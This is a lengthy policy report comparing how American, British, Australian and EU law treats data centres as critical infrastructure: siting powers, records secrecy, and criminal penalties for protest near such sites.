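West Virginia took siting power away from local government in 2025 with House Bill 2014, which stops counties and municipalities from enforcing zoning, noise and other land-use ordinances against data centres that the state certifies as "high impact". The exemption depends on that certification, which is part of the state's economic development programme, and not on critical infrastructure status. The state laws that the American Civil Liberties Union criticises for calling data centres critical infrastructure mostly concern crimes rather than zoning.

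Most recent state legislation has gone in the opposite direction. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 47 data-centre laws and resolutions that state legislatures had adopted in 2026 by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new regulations and nine cut back existing incentives, while only two increased incentives. Other bills would help or require local governments to use their zoning powers. Bernard tracks this legislation for an environmental justice group, but a few disputed classifications would not change the overall direction.

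Maine came closest to imposing a statewide moratorium, a temporary ban on new projects. Its legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on AI data centres that would last until Congress adopted comprehensive AI safety laws and other conditions were met. Bernard notes that objections to AI itself motivate some local activists but hardly appear in state bills, which are about power, water and land.

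Voters then took up the question on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Liu and colleagues put the number of successful measures to pause or restrict development at more than 40, including at least 17 total bans. The totals differ slightly, probably because the reporters counted slightly different sets of measures, but the industry lost almost everywhere on either count.

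Places with angry residents are more likely to hold a vote, so these results are not a random sample of American opinion. But they show that local governments still have power worth voting on. Liu and colleagues report that at least nine newly elected Democratic governors also campaigned on pausing or restricting data centres. More local votes are due in early 2027. State legislatures are the greater legal threat to local bans, because they gave cities and counties their zoning powers and can take them back, as West Virginia's did.

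### Whether the status changes the outcome

Nobody seems to have counted how many English data centres got permission against local wishes, and the number would depend on whether that means the wishes of the council or of residents. Ministers overruled the councils at Abbots Langley and Iver. At Potters Bar, the council approved a project that most residents opposed when researchers later polled them. A count of ministerial interventions would leave out Potters Bar, although people living beside the site might see no difference.

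The best American figure comes from Data Center Watch, a monitor run by the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs. It found that at least 106 data centres, representing about $198 billion of planned investment, were blocked or delayed amid community opposition in the first half of 2026. The figure combines blocked projects with delayed ones and leaves out those that officials approved despite objections, so it cannot show how often local opposition succeeds. But it is strong evidence against any claim that critical status has made American data centres unstoppable.

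In England, planning policy is more likely than the CNI designation to cause any shift towards approval. The policy sets out how councils should weigh the need for data centres, whereas councils must work out the designation's implications themselves. Supporters who credit the designation with unlocking sites and opponents who blame it are probably both overstating its effect. Removing it would leave the NSIP route, the substantial weight and the ministers' powers of intervention in place.

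Comparing data centres with freight warehouses would test the effect of critical status better than comparing data centre approvals before and after September 2024, because national planning policy also changed that December. The December policy asked councils to find suitable sites for both data centres and freight and logistics, but only data centres had gained critical status. If approvals of large data centres then rose much faster than approvals of large warehouses on similar land, the status might be part of the reason. The comparison would work best for decisions made before August 2026, when the policy changed again, and would still have to allow for the government's particular enthusiasm for AI.

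Researchers could also look at decisions in Scotland and Wales, because the designation covers the whole United Kingdom but English planning policy does not apply there. In England, they could read appeal decision letters and record whether the inspector gave critical status any weight separate from the general need for data centres. The best evidence that the status had made a difference would be a letter that counted it among the benefits and found that the benefits only just outweighed the harm. If inspectors mention the status only in passing, alongside a need that they must already weigh heavily under national policy, then councils are losing these appeals because of planning policy rather than the status.

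## Whether the status hides data centres from the public

Critical status by itself hides little about a data centre. In the United States, it gives operators a way to shield documents they voluntarily give the federal government. In Britain, it brings operators into closer contact with security agencies, whose records are secret. But when residents cannot find out who is building a data centre nearby, the reason is usually a private contract or a general exemption for business secrets. Both would exist without the status, so abolishing it would not give residents access to most of the records they want.

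### Non-disclosure agreements

Developers often ask local officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they will discuss a site. John writes that officials who sign cannot share information about the project, so residents cannot hold them to account while those officials negotiate over taxes, utilities and the environment. In Pima County, Arizona, officials signed such an agreement for a proposed complex called Project Blue. Residents learned in July 2025 that Amazon Web Services was the intended user, after the news site Arizona Luminaria obtained a county memo. Tucson's council rejected the project the following month.

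A contract cannot override a public-records law. If someone requests the memo, the county must apply the statute, and the agreement matters only as far as the statute protects commercial confidences. The agreements are effective mainly because they keep the public from learning about a project early. People cannot request records about a project they have never heard of, and officials may have been negotiating for a year by the time the developer files a public application. The ACLU wants to ban these agreements, which would deal with that problem.

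### What the American Act of 2002 protects

Congress passed the Critical Infrastructure Information Act in 2002 because companies were not telling the government about their weaknesses. A presidential commission had found infrastructure owners reluctant to share confidential business information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*. One proposed remedy was to exempt what they shared from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets anyone request government records.

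To gain the protection, an operator must send the material to the government voluntarily, not in response to a legal demand. The material must concern the security of critical infrastructure and must not normally be public. CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions* lists security tests, risk audits and past operational problems among the eligible material, so a report on why a data centre's backup cooling failed could qualify. The operator must expressly state that it expects protection. CISA's *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Protection* explains that it must also certify that the information is not "lawfully, properly, and regularly disclosed" to the public. Officials then acknowledge, validate and mark the submission under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2024).

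The Act relies on the general definition of critical infrastructure, not on the list of sixteen sectors, so a data-centre company can use the Act without any official designating the site. A site that only trains AI models fits that definition less easily.

Once the material qualifies, federal officials must refuse requests for it, without weighing the public interest in the particular case. The exemption also covers the submitter's identity, under the U.S. Code's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information* (2024). If CISA passes the material to a state or city, state disclosure laws cannot force its release. The Justice Department's *Homeland Security Law Contains New Exemption 3 Statute* (2003) describes this as a way to keep the protection consistent. Officials who see the material must have homeland-security duties and a need to know, and those outside the federal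 government must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to the PCII Program's *PCII Protections from Disclosure*. CISA (2024) warns that unauthorised release may bring criminal penalties.

The Act also limits lawsuits. Nobody may directly use a good-faith submission in a civil case without the operator's written consent. The Congressional Research Service (2003) noted exceptions to the bill's secrecy rules for criminal investigations and for disclosure to Congress. Suppose neighbours sue over smoke from a data centre's generators. They could not use the risk audit that the operator gave CISA, but they could still demand its maintenance logs through the normal pre-trial exchange of evidence. (Whether regulators may use protected information against an operator is a question about inspection powers.)

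The protection covers only the submission, so any agency or member of the public who lawfully obtains the same information from another source can use it as if it had never been submitted. A voluntary submission also does not satisfy a separate duty to report, so an operator cannot send its air-permit application to CISA and then tell the state that the contents are secret.

Santa Clara County in California submitted its digital map of property boundaries to the Department of Homeland Security, which accepted it as protected information. The county then refused to give the map to a campaign group for open government. In 2009 a state appeals court ordered the county to release it, holding that the Act restricts governments that receive protected information, not a government that submits its own records. By that reasoning, a city could not withhold a map of the pipes serving a data centre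 merely because it had sent the department a copy, though state law might give it another reason to refuse.

A later law, now in the U.S. Code, exempts reports of cyber incidents from federal, state, tribal and local disclosure laws, whether or not the company had to report. People living near a hacked data centre may therefore have no right to see what its operator told CISA.

### State exemptions for water and power records

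Most of what residents want to know about data centres is in state and local files. The best-known dispute arose in The Dalles, an Oregon city where Google has data centres. *The Oregonian*, a newspaper, asked the city how much water they used, and the local district attorney ordered the city to answer. The city sued the newspaper in 2021, arguing that the figures were a trade secret, which Oregon exempts from disclosure unless the public interest requires it. The city kept the figures private for more than a year without needing critical infrastructure status, then gave up the case in December 2022 and released them. They showed that Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water. Because the case settled, no court decided whether a company's water use can be a trade secret.

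California generally lets publicly owned utilities withhold customers' usage data, which can include a data centre's electricity use as well as a household's. Texas, by contrast, has an exemption specifically for critical infrastructure, which covers technical details of its particular vulnerabilities to terrorism. That exemption probably would not cover a data centre's annual water use, but it might cover a drawing that marks the one valve on which the centre's cooling depends.

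Since 2015, federal electricity law has also protected engineering details of critical electric infrastructure from federal and state disclosure laws, so officials might withhold parts of a data centre's grid-connection study. The protection doesn't cover information that simply gives a facility's general location. Location is hard to hide anyway, because a developer that needs rezoning has to identify the land.

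### The two British regimes

British law has two sets of rules on access to information, and neither mentions critical national infrastructure. (Scotland has its own, similar versions.) Both bind public authorities, not private operators, so a resident can only ask for what an authority holds, which may not be much. Ben Spencer told MPs that the government has limited information about the data-centre industry, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 13* (2026).

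The Freedom of Information Act 2000, the general law on access to information held by public authorities, exempts information if secrecy is required to safeguard national security. A tribunal has interpreted "required" as "reasonably necessary", so an authority must explain how release could cause harm but need not show that an attack is imminent. Even then, it must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A minister can sign a certificate confirming that the exemption was required, which is conclusive unless a tribunal overturns it on appeal.

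A different exemption covers information that comes from or relates to the security agencies, and it has no public-interest test. These agencies include the National Cyber Security Centre and NPSA, which is part of MI5. The more they advise operators and brief officials about particular sites, the more documents the exemption covers. This is the main way the British designation increases secrecy, and it requires no change to the Act.

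The Environmental Information Regulations 2004 cover information about energy, water, noise and emissions, so they apply to much of what neighbours ask about. They have no absolute exemption for the security agencies. An authority can withhold information on these grounds only if disclosure would adversely affect national security or public safety and the public interest favours withholding it. The authority must presume in favour of disclosure. It can also withhold information to protect commercial confidentiality, unless the information concerns emissions.

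There appears to be no published ruling on disclosing the power or water use of a commercial data centre. The closest case concerns mobile-phone masts. A public-health official asked Ofcom for their exact locations, and Ofcom refused, partly because criminals might attack them. In 2007 a tribunal accepted that releasing the locations carried some risk to public safety but held that the public interest in disclosure outweighed it. After several appeals, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that an authority may add together the harms that different exceptions guard against when weighing them against the public interest in disclosure. An authority asked about a data centre could therefore combine a small security risk with a small commercial one, though it would still have to identify each.

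Ofcom's register of data centres under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will include the names of operators' directors. Neither Spencer nor the minister said in that debate whether the public could see the register. Ofcom is a public authority, so anyone could ask for it, and Ofcom would need an exemption to refuse. Operators will not have to register a site's water use or its tenants.

### Secret orders about suppliers

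On 24 August 2026 the government proposed adding a new kind of order, the vendor-related direction, to the Bill. It would let a minister tell a company that provides an essential service to stop using a supplier whose products might threaten national security. A data-centre operator might, for example, have to remove a foreign-made control system from its cooling plant. David Chadwick, a Liberal Democrat MP, had moved a related amendment in February about removing or disabling hardware and software, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026).

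UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) contains text, tabled for the Lords committee in September, that would let the minister forbid the company to disclose the order's contents or existence. Anyone the minister consulted beforehand could face the same ban. The minister would have to consider the ban necessary and proportionate in the interests of national security, and the Bill's provisions for enforcing non-disclosure would apply.

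The text also requires the minister to publish a notice that names the recipient and summarises the order and the reasons for it. But the minister may leave out "anything" whose publication would be contrary to national security or might unreasonably harm someone's commercial interests. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reported that the recipient would have to be named but the supplier would not. The exception seems to be worded broadly enough for the minister to leave out the recipient's name as well.

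Martin compared the plan with the 2021 telecoms law that ministers used against Huawei. Under the new plan, ministers would not have to publicly designate a supplier as a risk or send it a copy of the order, but the telecoms law has no equivalent of the plan's public notice. An annual report to Parliament would include the number of orders given and the kinds of service the recipients provide, so even orders missing from the public notices would be counted. DCMS's *Memorandum from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport* (2026) presents the notice and the report as the means of scrutiny.

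A count does not let Parliament judge whether a particular order was justified. Spencer had already asked whether some part of Parliament could examine the Bill's general national security directions when ministers redact them, and raised the question again later in a point of order recorded by UK Parliament.

MPs rejected one Lords amendment to the Bill by 260 votes to 98 on 24 November, according to UK Parliament. The secrecy provisions could still change if the two Houses disagree on them. The government says that even after the Bill becomes law, it will not use the vendor power until regulations set a timetable for its decisions.

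If Parliament enacts these provisions, they will be the clearest British example of secrecy that applies because a company provides something essential. Ministers would specify in regulations who is covered, using the Bill's own tests rather than the 2024 designation. A hospital that rents space in a data centre might never learn that the government had considered part of the building unsafe.

### Australia and the European Union

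Australia ties secrecy to the status more directly. Under its 2018 Act, unauthorised disclosure of protected information is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The register of critical assets is not public. If the minister privately declares an asset critical, the declaration itself can be protected information, so a neighbour may be unable to find out whether a site has the status. Parliament narrowed the rule in 2024 to focus on information whose release could cause harm, and companies can now share their own information more easily.

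The European Union keeps each data centre's reported energy and water use confidential without relying on critical status. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report these figures, but officials publish only totals.

### One request under British and American law

Suppose a resident wants to know the peak power, annual water use, backup generators and tenants of a neighbouring 60-megawatt co-location site. They should ask whoever holds each record, because a council cannot release details of tenants it has never recorded.

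| Item | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Peak power | The total is often in the planning file and hard to withhold. Authorities can withhold detailed grid diagrams on security grounds. | The total is usually open if it is in a permit file. Some public utilities can withhold a customer's usage, and federal law can protect engineering details. |
| Annual water use | The water company must consider the request. It can refuse if release would harm a legitimate economic interest and the public interest favours secrecy. | This depends on the state. A city may claim a trade secret, as The Dalles did. |
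| Backup generators | Their number, size and emissions are normally on a public permit register. Authorities can withhold the layout of fuel stores. | Emissions data in air permits must be public. Authorities can often withhold security plans. |
| Tenants | Authorities can often withhold names as confidential or commercially sensitive, and on national security grounds for a defence tenant. | Authorities can often withhold names as confidential business information. A private landlord has no duty to answer. |

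In Britain, residents can ask the water company directly about a data centre's water use, because a tribunal ruled in 2015 that the privatised water companies are public authorities for requests for environmental information.

Information about the generators is the most accessible to the public. In England, a site needs an environmental permit if its generators can together burn fuel at a rate of 50 megawatts or more. Diesel generators turn roughly 40 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so generators supplying this site's 60 megawatts would burn fuel at about 150 megawatts, three times the threshold. The permit will usually record how many generators the site has and how often the operator tests them. The government can decide to keep information off the public register for national security reasons, but this does not happen automatically.

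If the resident asked CISA for an operator's protected submission containing all four answers, American federal law would block the whole request. The resident could still lawfully get some of the answers from the state's air regulator and the city's planning office. In Australia, a federal official who had learned the answers under the 2018 Act might commit an offence by passing them on, but the local council would apply its state's information law to its own planning file.

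### The security case and the reply

The security case for secrecy is that facts which may be harmless alone could help an attacker when combined. A list of tenants identifies the sites worth attacking, and details of power feeds and generators suggest how to disable them. The strikes in the Gulf show that this concern is not just theoretical. Officials also argue that operators will describe their weaknesses honestly only if they can rely on secrecy. This is the best argument for the 2002 Act, because without it the public might gain a right to see documents that operators would no longer send.

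Peak power is also sensitive at an AI site because it indicates how many chips the site can run. An advanced AI chip needs roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A 60-megawatt site could therefore run 30,000 to 40,000 of them, which is within the range that Barnett gives for training a leading model. A rival could use the power figure to estimate a developer's capacity, but the figure is worth publishing because citizens could use it to judge whether someone might be training such a model nearby.

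Opponents of secrecy can reply that the totals residents mostly want are of little use to attackers, who need details. Knowing that a site uses a quarter of a city's water, for example, helps people decide whether to approve another one, but does not reveal where the pipes run. A hostile state with satellites can also observe a good deal for itself, so secrecy about equipment such as gas turbines hinders neighbours more. In 2025 environmental lawyers sent an aircraft with a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in Memphis and counted 33 gas turbines giving off heat, when the company had applied for a permit for 15. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, has since sued the company for evading environmental standards, as John reports.

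The reply is strong for water, generators and total power, but weaker for tenants, because an attacker cannot identify a site's customers by photographing it. But an authority could publish the kinds of customer a site serves, such as health care, finance or AI development, without naming the customers. That would be enough to check a developer's claim to serve hospitals.

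## Whether protest at data centres becomes a more serious offence

Designating a data centre as critical infrastructure makes protest there a more serious offence only if a criminal law creates an offence or raises a penalty based on the kind of site. Many American states have such laws, but legislators wrote most of them to protect pipelines, and not all of them clearly cover data centres. England has a comparable offence, but its list of protected industries does not include data centres.

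### The American laws that followed the pipeline protests

In 2016 and 2017 thousands of people camped near the Standing Rock reservation in North Dakota to stop the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Oklahoma's legislature responded in 2017 by raising the penalties for trespass on critical infrastructure. It also made an organisation that conspires with offenders liable for ten times the individual fine, which can mean $1 million. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group of state legislators and companies, then used Oklahoma's law as the basis for a model bill that other states could copy. Nineteen states had similar laws when Oregon considered one, according to Truthout's *A New Bill in Oregon Could Criminalize Environmental Protest as “Terrorism”*.

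A prosecutor using one of these laws must usually prove that the site is of a listed type, that the owner had fenced it or put up signs, and that the defendant knowingly entered without permission. The defendant need not have damaged anything. The *US Protest Law Tracker*, from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which defends freedom of assembly, lists the penalties as of October 2025. In Florida, entering a marked site is a felony with a maximum of five years in prison, compared with the usual 60-day maximum for trespass on private land. Arkansas allows up to six years. In Kansas, entry alone is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year, but entry with intent to impede the site's operations is a felony that carries about two years. In Alabama, a trespasser who interrupts operations faces one to ten years.

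Several states also penalise people who never enter the site. Indiana allows a $100,000 fine for conspiring with an offender, and Alabama widened its definition of a "person" to include nonprofits. West Virginia's *HB 3504* (2025) makes it an offence to conspire to trespass on critical infrastructure if the trespass then happens. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit the offence, so a group that organises a lawful march does not become guilty if one marcher climbs the fence. A pending Minnesota bill would go further and make anyone who "recruits, trains, aids, advises" a trespasser liable for the damage the trespasser causes.

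Legislators have often softened these bills before passing them. Kentucky legislators dropped a ban on impeding a facility but kept one on tampering that makes its operations harmful or dangerous. Louisiana legislators removed a conspiracy offence and added an exemption for lawful picketing. But in 2024 Louisiana brought criminal damage to critical infrastructure under its racketeering law, which has a maximum sentence of 50 years. Campaigners can also face ruinous damages under ordinary civil law. In 2025 a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay the Dakota Access developer more than $660 million, mainly for defamation and for its alleged part in the protests. The judge later cut the award roughly in half.

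### Whether the state definitions include data centres

The wording of each state's law determines whether data-centre protesters could face heavier trespass penalties or the domestic terrorism charges that the ACLU warns about.

| Law or proposal | Sites it protects | Does it cover a data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida trespass law, 2024 | Pipelines and a range of "gas, electricity, water, mining, and telecommunications facilities", in ICNL's summary | Perhaps, as a telecommunications facility |
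| Indiana trespass law, 2019 | Listed energy, water, telecommunications and railway sites, and any "facility that is substantially similar" | Arguably, under the last phrase |
| Georgia domestic terrorism law, 2017 | Public or private systems that serve the public, including in finance and communication | Probably, if it hosts such services |
| Wyoming bill, 2018 | A list that named data centres | Yes, but the governor vetoed it |
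| ALEC draft, 2026 | A list that includes "cable landing stations, data centers, internet exchange points" | Yes |

The Wyoming bill would also have allowed fines of up to $100,000 for organisations that sponsored an action, according to AP's *Critical Infrastructure Bill Passes Wyoming Legislature*. The bill shows that the idea of adding data centres is older than the present backlash against them. A bill before Hawaii's legislature, *SB 2377* (2026), would add broadband and cable networks to the state's definition of critical infrastructure and make damaging such infrastructure a felony. A data centre would not automatically count as either kind of network, though the cables running into it might.

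ALEC's *Critical Infrastructure Security Act* is the clearest current attempt to bring data centres into these laws. A member submitted the draft for debate, and it becomes official ALEC policy only if the group's task force and board approve it. Because it explicitly lists data centres, a prosecutor would not have to show that an essential service relied on the site, and a site that only trains AI models would count. Entering a fenced or restricted area would be a misdemeanour. It would become a felony if the person intended damage, caused a substantial interruption to an essential service or had a previous conviction under the Act.

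The draft treats entry and campaign groups more leniently than some existing laws do. An organisation would be liable only if its agent committed the offence for its benefit, or if a senior manager authorised or "recklessly tolerated" it. Civil disobedience would not by itself prove terrorist intent. But the draft counts defacing a site as damage, and makes damage of any value a felony, so someone who sprayed a slogan on a data centre's wall could get a felony record.

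Much of the opposition to data centres comes before they open, when there is no service to interrupt. Louisiana's law covers construction sites for the facilities on its list. The ALEC draft has no such provision for data centres, and a court might doubt that a half-built one is already vital to the state.

### Louisiana's law in court

Louisiana's law has faced the most important court challenge. Legislators added pipelines to its list of critical infrastructure in 2018, and unauthorised entry became punishable by up to five years in prison, with or without hard labour. Police then arrested people protesting against the Bayou Bridge oil pipeline. In 2019, protesters sued together with landowners who had let protesters onto their property. Prosecutors never formally charged the protesters who sued.

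The plaintiffs' lawyer told the appeal judges that the law created a felony "not for damage or obstruction, but for mere presence", Courthouse News reported. The plaintiffs also argued that a pipeline, unlike a power plant or water treatment works, has no clearly defined premises, so nobody could tell where the offence began. They said legislators had passed the law to suppress protest.

The federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas rejected the challenge on 20 June 2025, according to Climate Litigation Database's *White Hat v. Murrill*. Bloomberg Law's *Pipeline Protesters Lose Suit Over Louisiana Land Trespass Law* reports that two of the three judges thought a lower court's narrower reading of the law had resolved any vagueness. They also found that the plaintiffs had not shown the law targeted particular messages, since the state had a valid interest in preventing damage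 and limiting trespass. Judge Stephen Higginson dissented, writing that the law did not "give notice of what conduct is actually prohibited".

Data-centre protesters would find the vagueness argument harder to make, because a working data centre normally has a fence and a gate, while a pipeline can run under someone else's field. The ruling therefore leaves them with less protection than the pipeline protesters hoped to win.

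Louisiana has since extended the law. Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 804 (HB 429)* (2026) says that since 1 August flying a drone over critical infrastructure has counted as unauthorised entry. Power plants are on the state's list, so a campaigner who used a drone to count turbines at a gas plant built for a data centre could face a felony charge. Unauthorised entry can now also be terrorism, punishable by five to twenty years at hard labour, if the person meant to intimidate or coerce civilians, or to influence the government through intimidation or coercion. Nearly every protest aims to influence the government, so protesters' main safeguard is that prosecutors must prove intimidation or coercion.

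### England's separate list of key national infrastructure

English law uses a similar term for a different thing. Critical national infrastructure (CNI) is the administrative status that data centres received in 2024. "Key national infrastructure" is a list in section 7 of the *Public Order Act 2023*, which makes it an offence to interfere with the use or operation of anything on the list. Parliament's original list covered:

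- roads, railways, airports and harbours
- oil and gas processing, storage and delivery
- onshore oil and gas exploration and production
- onshore electricity generation
- newspaper printing

This list omits water and health care, which are CNI sectors, and includes newspaper printing, which is not one. The 2024 designation therefore had no effect on section 7.

A court can convict only if it finds that the defendant intended to interfere with the infrastructure or was reckless about doing so. Interference means preventing the infrastructure from being used "to any extent" for any of its intended purposes, and includes significantly delaying its use. The maximum sentence is 12 months in prison and a fine. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they had a reasonable excuse or were acting mainly in a trade dispute. The Home Office told MPs in its *Post-legislative scrutiny of the Public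 Order Act 2023* (2026) that the defendant's conduct must also be capable of causing serious disruption, but section 7 contains no such requirement.

Ministers can add an industry to the list of key national infrastructure by regulations that both Houses approve, without a new Act. They have done this once, for life sciences, including animal-testing laboratories, on 12 February 2026. No proposal to add data centres has come to light, but the precedent would make one easier. The policing minister told a Commons committee that life sciences employed more than 350,000 people, helped the country prepare for pandemics and had become a deliberate target of protest, according to Hansard's *Interference With Use or Operation of Key National Infrastructure* (2025). Ministers already call data centres vital to the economy and national security, and could make much the same case for adding them once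 a protest had disrupted one.

One MP on that committee asked, "What next? Where does this stop?" Others said the police already had powers over harassment, damage and obstruction. Sir Roger Gale, a Conservative, thought the 2023 Act "good and necessary" but said animal testing did not belong in it.

The High Court has allowed two challenges to the life-sciences regulations to proceed, and no judgment has been reported in either. The charity Animal Aid argues that Parliament meant the list to cover only infrastructure "essential to national life", according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court Grants Permission for Judicial Review Challenge to Public Order Regulations*. It also says ministers consulted the industry but no animal-rights groups. The law firm Bates Wells, which acts for the other claimants, says police have already used the new provision to arrest two people outside a site that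 breeds dogs for experiments.

If Animal Aid wins on the meaning of "infrastructure", ministers might still be able to add data centres to the list, because data centres fit the ordinary sense of the word much better than a dog-breeding site does. A ruling on consultation could help data-centre campaigners more, if it required ministers to consult them first.

Adding data centres to section 7 would make more conduct criminal, but protesters already face heavier penalties under other laws. Since 2022, intentionally or recklessly causing a public nuisance has carried up to ten years in prison, wherever it happens. Even without critical status, an operator can also ask a court for an injunction that bans named or unnamed people from blocking its site. Breaking the injunction can lead to up to two years in prison, twice the section 7 maximum.

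Human Rights Watch (2026) says the government has kept expanding its powers to restrict protest, most recently through the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Lord Macdonald's review of public order law reached the Home Secretary on 29 May 2026, but ministers had not published it by the summer recess, according to the Free Speech Union's *Major policing reforms delayed until Autumn as Labour changes its leader*.

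### Prohibited places and protected sites

Two other laws could make entering a British data centre a crime, and ministers could apply either to a particular site without changing section 7.

The National Security Act 2023 creates "prohibited places", mainly defence land and sites that the intelligence agencies use. A person who enters one without authorisation, and who knows or ought to know that they have none, faces up to six months in prison. Entering or approaching one for a purpose prejudicial to the country's safety or interests carries up to 14 years. Police can also order people to leave the area next to a prohibited place. Ministers can declare further sites if this is reasonably necessary for national security, and they must consider what information a site stores or processes. A data centre with military customers would be an obvious candidate.

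Protesters could have a "prejudicial" purpose even if they believe they are making the country safer. In 1961 anti-nuclear campaigners planned to enter an airbase at Wethersfield in Essex and stop aircraft from taking off. The following year the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld their convictions under an earlier secrets law with similar wording. It did not accept that their belief in disarmament made their purpose harmless. People who tried to halt military computing at a prohibited data centre could therefore face a much more serious charge than trespass.

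Trespass in England is usually a civil matter, but the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 makes it an offence on a "protected site", with a maximum sentence of six months in prison. Nuclear sites are protected automatically. The Home Secretary can designate other sites, including private land if national security justifies it. Prosecutors need the Attorney General's consent to bring a case. No commercial data centre is publicly known to be a protected site or a prohibited place.

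### What free-speech and assembly rights protect

In the United States, the First Amendment protects speech and assembly on public streets and pavements. Officials may limit the time, place and manner of a protest there if the limits do not depend on its message, are narrowly drawn and leave protesters other ways to express it. But the amendment does not give people a general right to protest on private land against the owner's wishes, so it seldom helps those arrested inside a data centre's fence.

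The First Amendment helps protect the protesters' supporters. In 1969 the US Supreme Court held that the government cannot punish people for advocating lawbreaking unless they mean to cause it imminently and are likely to succeed. In 1982 it held that a civil-rights organisation was not liable for violence merely because some people in its boycott had committed it.

In Britain, Articles 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect expression and peaceful assembly. The state can restrict both, but only by law, for an accepted purpose such as preventing disorder, and in proportion to that purpose. Courts ask whether the purpose is important enough, whether the restriction helps to achieve it, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the restriction fairly balances the interests of the protester and everyone else. Judges do not always apply these tests to each defendant,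 because the definitions of some offences already take that balance into account.

Critical status could influence this test, though it does not satisfy it by itself. A prosecutor could cite the 2024 designation to show how important it is to keep data centres running. That argument would be fair for a site that handles emergency calls but weak for one that only trains models, because a delayed delivery there would harm hardly anyone outside the company.

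Courts have disagreed about the ban on Palestine Action, a group whose members damaged military aircraft and arms factories. The government banned it as a terrorist organisation in 2025. In February 2026, the High Court ruled that the Home Secretary had not followed her department's policy or struck a fair balance (Metzer, *Divisional Court quashes Palestine Action proscription*, 2026). The Court of Appeal upheld the ban in June, according to the World Socialist Web Site, which opposes the ban (*UK Court of Appeal confirms Palestine Action ban*, 2026). British terrorism law can cover serious damage to any property if people do it to advance a political cause and to influence the government. A group that sabotaged data centres could therefore be banned whether or not the data centres were designated as critical infrastructure.

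### A march, a blocked gate and a damaged substation

If 200 people marched to a data centre in England and filled the road outside for two hours, the charges they could face would depend more on the road than on the building. The section 7 list includes every road with an A or B number, so marchers who significantly delay traffic on the A4 through Slough could already face up to 12 months in prison. On an unnumbered road through an industrial estate, police would have to rely on ordinary offences such as obstructing the highway. John McDonnell, whose constituency includes Heathrow, told the Commons committee that villagers who had for decades sat in the road to oppose a third runway now risked 12 months in prison.

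If ministers added data centres to the list of key national infrastructure, people marching on an unnumbered road outside one would face a new legal risk. Even if the computers kept running, a prosecutor could argue that the march had stopped engineers or customers from using the site "to any extent". A court would still have to consider whether the marchers had a reasonable excuse, and they should have a good one if the march was short, peaceful and on a route agreed with the police. In most American states, the critical-infrastructure laws would not apply to a march that stayed outside the site.

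Suppose ten people chain themselves across the only vehicle gate for six hours. In England they could face up to six months in prison for "locking on" if the act could cause serious disruption. If they were on the operator's land, they might also be guilty of aggravated trespass, which carries up to three months. Adding data centres to section 7 would raise the longest possible term from six months to twelve, so the addition would matter most in a case like this. In the United States, people who stayed on the public side of the gate would normally face minor obstruction charges. If they were a few steps inside the gate, they could be committing a felony under a law like Kansas's that also covered data centres, because they intended to impede the site's operations.

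Damaging a substation that supplies a data centre is a serious offence in both countries, whatever the data centre's status. Criminal damage in England carries up to ten years in prison, or life if the offender used fire or meant to endanger someone's life. Section 7 of the *Public Order Act 2023* would probably add nothing, because its electricity category covers generation of at least 100 megawatts and does not mention substations. American federal law allows up to 20 years in prison for causing more than $100,000 of damage to an energy facility. The bombing of the substation in Mesa, Arizona, reportedly caused $148,000 of damage, though the charges reported so far are under state law. Neither the First Amendment nor the Convention protects someone who bombs a substation.

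### Police monitoring, arrests and threats

American police were watching opponents of data centres before the Mesa bombing. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a Philadelphia fusion center where police agencies share intelligence, warned that violent extremists were "likely interested" in attacking AI data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin and found little evidence of a specific threat in it, as they report in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The bulletin's examples included an internet user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, references to the science-fiction novel *Dune* and a Facebook meme. The center acknowledged having no specific information about plans to attack local sites, but said that three planned data centres could attract protests.

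The bulletin also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk from violent extremists, which blurs the distinction courts draw between advocacy and violence. Police have good reason to check whether someone who talks about burning down a building means it, but much less reason to treat a disruptive protest as a step towards terrorism. The center sent its warning to police agencies across the country. As reported, the bulletin does not rely on a state having designated data centres as critical infrastructure, so removing that status would not necessarily stop the monitoring.

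Gliha and Freeman reported in September 2026 that police had also arrested residents at public meetings about data centres and that local officials had received threats. A law on entering critical infrastructure would not normally apply to a public meeting in a council chamber. The arrests are evidence of how heated local disputes have become, but they do not show that critical infrastructure status has made protest a more serious offence.

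British campaigners held protests in several places on 27 and 28 February 2026, including one with banners outside the energy department in London, according to Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty Data Centres* (2026). The next month a private security company published Security on Screen's *Data Centre Threat Report* (2026), which listed Global Action Plan and Friends of the Earth in its threat matrix alongside organised crime and hostile-state espionage. The report was a commercial product, not a police assessment, but operators who buy such reports may come to see protest by charities as the same sort of problem as espionage.

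### The security case and the figures that would test it

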